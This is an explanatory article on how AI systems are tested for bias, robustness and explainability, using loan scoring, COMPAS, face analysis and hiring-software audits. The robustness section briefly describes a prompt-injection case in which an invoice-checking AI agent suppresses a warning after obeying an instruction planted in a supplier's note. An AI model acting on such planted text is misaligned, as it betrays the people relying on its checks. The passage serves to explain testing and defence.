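# Bias, robustness and explainability testing of AI systems: who should perform it and how independence is ensured

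## What the tests measure and who can run them

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants a recruiter interviews and which hospital patients need a doctor soon. Testers run such a system on a set of cases, or review cases it has already handled, and measure how well it did and for whom. A bias test measures whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. A robustness test measures how well performance holds up when inputs, users or conditions change, or when someone alters the inputs to cause errors. An explainability test checks whether people can get reasons for an output and whether those reasons are true.

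The team that built a system can run all of these tests, and so can colleagues in another department, an outside firm, an auditor chosen by a regulator, or a journalist with a public records request. They can reach different verdicts on the same system because one of them made a mistake or because they measured different things.

### Bias

The lender uses a model to score loan applicants and approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. Suppose the lender knows exactly who would repay, although no real lender could.

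| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 450 | 300 |
| Approved, would not repay | 50 | 50 |
| Selection rate (share of the group approved) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Share of good payers approved | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False approval rate (share of bad payers approved) | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Share of approvals repaid | 0.90 | 0.857 |

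The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so the model fails. The rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring and guides enforcement agencies, but it is not the legal test of discrimination. A tester can easily apply it to lending because it requires only data on who applied, who was approved and which group each person belongs to, though many organisations never collected the group data.

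Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 450 of 600 in group A and 300 of 400 in group B, a rate of 0.75 in both groups. The model passes this test because creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in either group.

The last two rows of the table support opposite conclusions. Bad payers in group A get loans more often than bad payers in group B, which favours A. But approved borrowers in group B default more often (14.3% against 10%), which could be taken as evidence that the lender sets a lower standard for B. A tester could use correct figures to report that the model disadvantages group B, treats the groups alike or favours group B.

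Better engineering would not clear this up, because the measures are tied together. Write p for the share of a group who would repay, t for the share of good payers approved and v for the share of approvals repaid. Approved good payers are then a fraction t × p of the group. They make up a share v of all approvals, so approved bad payers must be t × p × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the share of bad payers in the group, 1 − p, gives

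false approval rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

For group A that is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 0.125, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.75 = 0.083. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that when p differs between groups and v does not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across groups.

To match group A on both error rates, the lender would have to approve 75 bad payers in group B instead of 50, and the share of approvals repaid there would drop to 0.80. To match A on the share repaid while still approving 0.75 of the good payers, it would have to cut B's false approval rate to 0.056, which would widen the gap in false approval rates. To equalise selection rates by approving more of group B, it would need 500 approvals in a group with only 400 good payers. Even a model that made no errors would not equalise selection rates. It would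 approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the flawed model's.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general version for scores. It considers two conditions. The first is calibration, which means that a score of, say, 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of the outcome in each group. The second is that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in each group. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people with the outcome, or if prediction is perfect. Even meeting both approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by experienced loan officers.

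This conflict came to public notice in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts and jails to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica called the tool biased. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a medium or high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of black defendants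 and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

Chouldechova's equation explains most of the dispute. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to produce unequal error rates. The product passed the measure its seller used and failed the one the journalists used. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) summarises the mathematics as "you can't have it all" and leaves the choice of measure to the people with a stake in it. Somebody therefore has to choose, ideally before anyone has seen the results, because a tester and a tested organisation that choose afterwards can nearly always find a measure that gives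 a good result.

All of these measures except the selection rate also depend on a recorded outcome. For COMPAS, that outcome was a new arrest rather than a new crime, and police may arrest members of one group more readily than members of another for the same conduct. The lender's records have a more obvious gap, since it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It could calculate the selection rates and the share of approved loans that were repaid, but it would have to estimate the other measures.

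The measured gap also depends partly on chance. Another 1,000 applicants from each group would give slightly different rates, even with the same model and population. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two selection rates is 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n], where a and b are the rates and n is the number of people in each group. For the lender's gap of 0.15, the margin is about 0.04, so the true gap probably lies between 0.11 and 0.19. With 50 people per group, the margin is about 0.19, so the same measured gap would be compatible with a true gap of 0.34, no gap, or a small gap in group B's favour.

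Ratios are no more reliable in small samples. If a lender approved half of each group in the long run, samples of 50 per group would still give an impact ratio below 0.8 about one time in four. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ. Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of these false alarms. Under the rule's official text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths might not count as adverse impact when it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a ratio above four-fifths might count when the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

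These numbers are losing legal weight in US federal policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review describes the plan as a statement of intent that changes no law by itself, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. For lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already adopted a rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports claims of disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Such claims allege that a neutral-looking policy falls harder on one group, whatever its intent. They survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state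 laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), so a lender making car loans in several states would still have reason to know its impact ratio.

### Robustness and explainability

The lender's figures describe one batch of applicants in one period. Suppose a factory that employed many people in group B closes, and 60 of the 300 good payers approved in that group can no longer repay. The share of the group's approvals that are repaid falls from 0.857 to 0.686, but the selection rates stay the same, so a tester who repeated only the impact ratio would miss the problem. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. Testers can check for it by trying the system on applicants from other places, later years or harder economic times.

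Random noise comes from ordinary errors, such as an applicant mistyping their income, a scanner misreading a digit, or a field being left empty. The tester introduces such errors on purpose and counts how many decisions change.

A deliberate attack differs from noise because someone is searching for a change that produces the result they want. A broker who submits hundreds of applications might discover that moving a debt from one card to another turns a rejection into an approval. A model can handle thousands of random errors and still fail on one well-chosen change, so a good average under noise is poor evidence that the model can resist attacks. Systems that read free text can also be manipulated by instructions planted in the text. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks invoices and suppresses a warning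 it should have raised because of an instruction in a supplier's note. A loan applicant could try the same in a covering letter.

A rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while a manager or regulator is more likely to want a description of the whole model, including which factors count, how heavily, and for whom. Both kinds of explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, so they need to be tested for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the output. Suppose a rejection letter cites low income, but the model would have rejected the applicant at twice the income because of their postcode. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and an applicant who responds by finding a better-paid job will be rejected again. It also hides possible bias if most people in that postcode belong to group B.

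An explainability test can check several things, and the easiest is whether an explanation exists. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommends that an audit cover whether a system is explainable enough for the people concerned to question whether its outputs are justified. They cannot do that with a false explanation, so testers also have to check whether the explanation is faithful, for instance by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the decision changes.

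### Who can run the tests

If the lender bought its model, the seller is the provider (the organisation that supplies an AI system) and the lender is the deployer (the organisation that uses it on people). Either can be the tested organisation. There are five kinds of possible tester, and the table shows who usually holds which powers over each.

| Kind of tester | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who controls publication? |
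|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own test: the team that made or deployed the system | The team or its manager | The tested organisation | The team | The tested organisation |
| Internal independent review: staff who did not build the system and do not report to those who did | Senior management or the board | The tested organisation | Senior management or the board | The tested organisation |
| Commissioned audit: an outside body that the tested organisation chooses and pays | The tested organisation | The tested organisation | The tested organisation, by contract | Usually the tested organisation, by contract |
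| Appointed audit: an outside body that someone other than the tested organisation chooses and pays | A regulator, court or customer, for example | Whoever appoints, or another third party | The law or a contract, if it gives the auditor rights | Depends on the terms of appointment |
| Uninvited test: outsiders without the tested organisation's agreement | The testers themselves | The testers or their funders | Nobody grants any; testers use what is public | The testers |

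ProPublica's work on COMPAS was an uninvited test. Florida's open-records law supplied what Northpointe had no reason to offer.

The four questions along the top of the table determine how independent a tester is. An organisation that appoints its tester can avoid the strict ones. If it also pays, the tester has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it next year's contract. Control of access can determine the result before testing begins. If the lender provides 50 files per group when it could have provided 1,000, even an honest and expert auditor cannot distinguish the lender's gap of 0.15 from no gap. If the lender also controls publication, it could truthfully announce that it approves good payers from both groups at exactly the same rate, and withhold the impact ratio of 0.70.

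Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 by who controls the tester. Self-review gets 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, review by an outside organisation that the audited body pays gets 2, and review by an outside organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights, gets 3. Internal independent review, as the table defines it, sits a little above grade 1 because its staff do not report to the builders. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that most outside audits of algorithms are at grade 2. They wrote the scale for audits of AI agents, but it applies easily to the lender too. It fits uninvited testers badly, because they have no tie to the tested organisation but also no right to see anything.

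They also grade whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence and, if the auditor is itself an AI, whether it shares components, and therefore blind spots, with the system under test. The lowest of the three grades counts for the whole audit. A regulator-appointed auditor that ran the tested company's own model on the company's self-reported logs would score zero. That seems right, but the numbers in their model are less reliable because they assumed them rather than measured them. They set the chance that an internal team reports a fault at 0.6, and their results imply about 0.9 for a paid outside firm and 1 for a regulator's appointee.

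A tester with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its internal workings, such as the model's parameters and code. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adds "outside-the-box" information, which includes the data that developers used for training. Black-box access is enough to compare selection rates, or to enter a thousand incomes with typos and count how many decisions change. It is not enough to compare the shares of approved loans that were repaid, because the repayment records are in the lender's accounts. As an example of what white-box access allows, Diakopoulos describes a tester who uses a language model's parameters to train it a little further and see whether its safeguards survive. More access also exposes more trade secrets and personal data, so he would match access to the questions the audit has to answer.

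The practical case for self-testing is strong. The lender's staff know what each field in the application form means, hold the repayment records, and can run the tests before launch and after every change without negotiating a contract. An outsider can test before launch only if the lender invites it or a law requires it. In 2024 NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. BSA, a software trade group, had warned the agency that forcing firms to publish internal assessments would make them examine themselves less thoroughly. That argument is self-interested but may well be correct.

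Outsiders also make mistakes that a well-informed insider would probably catch. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had processed its data wrongly, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the predictive values, including the 63% and 59% that figured in Northpointe's defence. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its main charge. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

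One argument for outside testing is that developers have an incentive to pass their own systems. The lender's model team chose the design, probably has a launch date to meet, and would have to report its own failure. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest", and NTIA concluded that self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough. Diakopoulos would not call a product team's test of its own work an audit, and he thinks the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has.

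Northpointe's study of its own product, COMPAS, reported better results than ProPublica's analysis. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one who reoffended had the higher score 63.6% of the time; Northpointe had reported 68%. High scorers were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as low scorers in ProPublica's analysis and 5.6 times as likely in Northpointe's. A sceptic of self-testing would expect this difference, but it proves little because the studies covered different defendants. Other developers also checked their own products. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, whom ProPublica cites, looked at 19 US risk instruments and found that most had only one or two US studies of their validity, often by the instrument's developers. Desmarais could find no substantial body of US research on whether the scores were racially biased.

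Testing by outsiders is also more credible. If Northpointe had published a table showing that errors fell equally on both races, few critics would have believed it, even if the table had been right. Outsiders also bring expertise that the builder may lack or may not have thought to use. ProPublica took its method of comparing error rates from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre, of the Salvation Army's correctional services programme. Whiteacre examined a different risk score on 532 men in a work-release programme and found that it had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. He used a simple table of predictions against outcomes and urged correctional facilities to draw up their own.

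## Uninvited tests of face analysis and résumé screening

ProPublica needed Florida's records law to test COMPAS, but an outsider may need only an account to test software that a company sells over the internet. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, which guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, and one of the three products was Microsoft's.

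### Gender Shades

Existing photo collections were of little use for testing accuracy on darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, about 22 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A product could have got all of them wrong and still scored above 95% overall.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face for sex and for skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists. A dermatologist then settled the skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This coarse split reduced the effect of one-step labelling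 errors. Darker women made up 21.3% of the set, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where they were developed. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on existing tests of this kind. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product assigned to the wrong sex in April and May 2017.

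| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have thought all three products fairly good. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin tone alone would also have hidden most of the problem. Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and almost all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for that group has a margin of error of about five points.

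Photo quality was a more serious worry, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and made no errors on anyone else. The South African subset contained only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for lighter women could have been as high as 10%, still far below 23.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photos, which outsiders could not see.

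### Did publicity fix the products?

Each company received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the other firms' names removed, and the press reported the results in February 2018. That August, for *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photos through new versions of the three products and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| | Named in 2018? | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
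|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

Comparing the three named firms with the two unnamed ones cannot show the effect of being named, because nobody knows how much the unnamed firms' error rates changed. Amazon's error rate on darker women might have been 31% in 2017 too, or it might have been 50%, in which case Amazon had improved about as much as IBM without being named. Two firms would also make a small comparison group, and Kairos was an odd choice for it because its chief executive had already responded publicly to Gender Shades.

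The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the study very probably prompted them to act, or at least to act sooner. It is less clear whether publicity was the cause. IBM already had updated results for Buolamwini to present in February 2018, so it must have started work before most of the coverage, after a private warning that publication was coming. That warning was still outside pressure, but of a different kind from publicity.

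The improvement may also not extend to other faces. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photos, but the 2018 paper explained how to reassemble the set, so a company could have tuned its product to those 1,270 faces.

IBM ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini had measured. IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted them all. Both rates could be right, and which one matters depends on what IBM's customers did with low-confidence answers, which the testers had no way to find out.

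Amazon objected that the study had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and so showed nothing about the accuracy of face recognition, which identifies a person. The two tasks do differ, and Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also urged caution in drawing conclusions from such studies. Face recognition could still have the same problem, however, and NIST was by then able to test for it.

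### NIST's standing test

NIST tests face recognition algorithms continuously. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm, and NIST runs it on photographs that it never releases. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the tests as free, black-box and public, and stresses that they are not a certification. Developers cannot hide a bad score, because NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* rules out anonymous entries. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they may generally submit only once every four months, partly to discourage them from tuning an algorithm by trial and error.

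NIST keeps its test images secret and repeats the test, which addresses two weaknesses of Gender Shades. But the developer decides whether to enter and which algorithm to submit, so the test is not uninvited, and the algorithm NIST measures may not be the one a police force bought years ago.

A face search compares a new photo with a gallery of stored ones and reports any match that scores above a threshold. A miss is a failure to find someone who is in the gallery, and a false alarm is a match to somebody else when the person is not in it. In 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in face recognition, based on 18.27 million images. When comparing two photos at a time, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

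ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, replied in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the worst results came from weak algorithms, some of which had never been used outside a laboratory. It pointed out that NIST had found "undetectable" differences in false alarms for some of the most accurate search algorithms. That is a good argument against banning the technology because of its average performance, but someone whose local shop uses one of the other algorithms may still face biased results.

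More recent results support part of ITIF's case. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and some as insensitive to demographic group, and reports that some developers have reduced the differences between groups since 2019. It also finds that the leading algorithms' error rates generally still vary by group, much more for false alarms than for misses. False alarms are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

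The current search test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings and about 858,000 visa-quality search photos. NIST lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it divides people into eight groups by region of birth and sex. NIST's examples include false-alarm rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

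These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. The gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST estimates the rate per comparison by dividing each group's false-alarm rate by the number of stored faces from that group. This cuts the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. The two groups therefore fare about equally badly, although their raw ratios differ widely.

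NIST also gives an invented example of how small rates grow. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. Ignoring matches between the sexes, the expected number of false matches per search is

women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2
men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery would produce about 200 false alarms, and a thousand such searches for men would produce about 8, even though the gallery contains four times as many men as women. People who dismissed the 2019 findings because the error rates were tiny had not multiplied those rates by the number of comparisons.

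Some critics say NIST's photos are too good to represent grainy security footage. NIST concedes that it cannot cover every kind of bad image, but answers that the gaps in false alarms between demographic groups appear even with good ones. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes these gaps to similar-looking faces and to groups that were scarce in the training data. The critics have a point about misses, which depend heavily on photographic problems such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height.

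A false alarm can contribute to a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. Police usually made these arrests after a person had reviewed the suggested match, and testing the algorithm alone does not measure how careful that review was. NIST advises users to know which algorithm they have and to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms.

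### Changing only the name

Outsiders testing hiring software cannot look up whether an applicant deserved an interview, as they can look up the correct identity of a face. Paired testing does not require this information. The tester submits the same résumé twice, changing only the name or another sign of the applicant's group, such as membership of a women's society. If the results differ by more than the system's ordinary randomness, the change must have caused the difference.

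Economists first used the method on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names got calls from 9.65% of employers, and those with typically black names got calls from 6.45%.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of résumés to a screening model. The model advances both versions in 300 pairs, neither in 620, only the version with a white name in 50, and only the version with a black name in 30. The selection rates are 0.35 and 0.33, so the impact ratio is 0.94 and easily passes the four-fifths rule. If these were 2,000 unrelated applicants, the gap of 0.02 would have a margin of error of 0.04 and could be chance. With pairs, the tester can set aside the 920 with equal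 results, which carry no information about which name does better. Among the other 80, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time if the name made no difference.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early test of language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used over 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations to test models that score how closely two texts match, as a recruiter's search tool might. The models showed a statistically significant preference for white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and for female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages don't measure how many more white candidates would have got through.

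Later work on chat models found the opposite. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, and then swapped the names. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling models to avoid discrimination largely removed the bias when the prompt was simple. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

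The studies do not necessarily contradict each other. A model that matches texts works differently from one trained to converse politely, and that training may have overcorrected. But Karvonen and Marks's results make it hard to reach a general verdict on a model, because a few sentences of context were enough to create a bias that a simpler test had missed. Outsiders cannot see an employer's actual instructions to the model. The employer may also remove names before the model reads anything, or have a recruiter check every rejection. Developers also replace their models so often that a careful study may describe a product nobody uses any more.

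### Access, legal risk and capacity

One remedy is to ask real users to donate data about their own experience, which Diakopoulos considers better evidence than data from simulated users. For instance, job applicants could pool their applications and rejections, although they would still not know why the employer rejected them.

Such projects depend on the company's tolerance. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, saying that their tool collected other people's data without permission. The objection had some merit, since a company that lets anyone who claims to be a researcher collect data will eventually let in an impostor, but acting on it also allowed Facebook to end a study of itself.

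US researchers long feared prosecution as well, because the federal anti-hacking law forbids unauthorised access to computers and some prosecutors read this to cover breaches of a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites with fake profiles, a federal court in Washington held that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under that law. Companies could still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Buolamwini and Gebru had largely avoided these legal risks by testing products as a paying developer would use them.

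*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. To exclude people who falsely claim to be such researchers, it suggests that researchers follow rules for disclosing flaws and that universities or other trusted bodies help decide who qualifies. This seems a reasonable trade, although a company could withdraw a voluntary promise. The promise also wouldn't oblige the company to respond to what the researchers find. No law required IBM, Microsoft or Face++ to do anything about Gender Shades; IBM and Microsoft responded in detail, and Face++ said little in English.

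Legal protection also does little for people who lack the resources to run the tests. Gender Shades needed 1,270 public portraits and a dermatologist, but testing a large language model in several languages can take a lot of computing power, and many researchers rely on credits from the companies they are testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the power to design a test from control of the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Among the African projects, Adan and colleagues found that teams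 that designed their own tests without controlling those resources never achieved more than partial independence.

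## Hiring-software companies that paid for their own audits

A company can remove most of the obstacles that outside testers face by inviting them to test its system. In 2020 two US sellers of hiring software, pymetrics and HireVue, each invited an outside tester and paid for the audit. These were commissioned audits, because each company chose its tester.

### Northeastern University at pymetrics

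pymetrics asks job applicants to play 12 online games that are supposed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer has 50 to 100 of its good employees play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to tell them apart from a sample of other players. The model then recommends applicants who play like the good employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics runs it on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000, whose sex and race it knows. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, pymetrics says it rebuilds the model or abandons it.

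Computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston checked this procedure in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe five questions in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, within a scope they had agreed with the company in advance.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
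| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and the training data | No, and they use no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Can bad data get a biased model past the check? | Invented employee data designed to do so | They never succeeded |
| Can staff release a biased model? | Studied the release procedure | The software would not stop them, but a second data scientist reviews the model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
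| Does data cleaning distort the check? | Filled in missing data by other methods and recalculated the ratio | It made little difference |

An outsider with only an applicant's account could hardly have answered any of these questions. The last one arose because pymetrics fills in skipped games with the middle value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that the pattern of skipped games differed between racial groups, so this could have made a biased model look less biased than it was. They could rule this out only because they had the data.

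pymetrics gave them its source code and eight of the working files in which its staff build models. One file was blank and six came from finished projects, five of which pymetrics said it had picked at random. The last came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They assumed that the company had given them typical material, and watched an employee build and release a model to confirm it. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run.

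The auditors were also unusually open about money. Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments that did not depend on the result. The auditors say they received all of it before they delivered their findings. They had considered working unpaid, but decided that this would set a precedent under which only people with other funding could be auditors. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors, which protected the company's secrets. To protect the audit's independence, he would have had to promise not to work for pymetrics later.

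pymetrics had 30 days to review anything the auditors planned to publish. It could remove trade secrets and ask them to mention any repairs it had begun, but it could not edit the findings. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page carries the contract, the budget and the auditors' own report, with one section on model training blacked out at the company's request. The later academic paper has four pymetrics employees among its eight authors, although it states that they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results.

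Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics had passed. They listed what they had agreed to leave out of the audit. They would not question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, or examine combinations such as black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work, which they felt unqualified to judge. They also did not audit the yearly check that pymetrics said it ran on the people who had applied for each job.

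### What happened to real applicants

The last omission mattered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed pymetrics' recommendations on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. But employers fill one job at a time, so the paper also calculated the ratio for each position. Among the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 82 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, even after correcting for hundreds of tests. About a quarter of all applications from black candidates went to those 82 positions.

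An invented example shows how pooling hides this. Two jobs each attract 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants. The first model recommends 600 white and 420 black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The second recommends 500 white and 550 black applicants, a ratio of 1.10. Together they recommend 1,100 white and 970 black applicants, a ratio of 0.88, which passes even though the second job's result does not help black applicants for the first job.

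Pymetrics checked each model separately, so Wilson and colleagues avoided the mistake of pooling. The more likely explanation is that pymetrics checked its models on the reference group, and the people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently. The auditors had raised this concern themselves but were partly reassured by the yearly check on real applicants, which they had not audited. Leaving out combined groups of race and sex probably did less harm, because Bommasani and colleagues found that the disparities for these groups resembled those for race alone.

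The two studies can both be right, since some of the 82 models may date from before the audit, or from projects where the employer asked for changes, which the audit did not cover. Still, the auditors wrote that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which a reader could easily take as a statement about real applicants. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, says the company hired Northeastern to ensure that its tests had no disparate impact on race or gender. The auditors confirmed only that pymetrics' own pre-release check worked as the company described it.

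### ORCAA at HireVue

HireVue sells video interviews and games scored by software. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who was well known for criticizing algorithms in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the ones it builds for individual employers. The software rated each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

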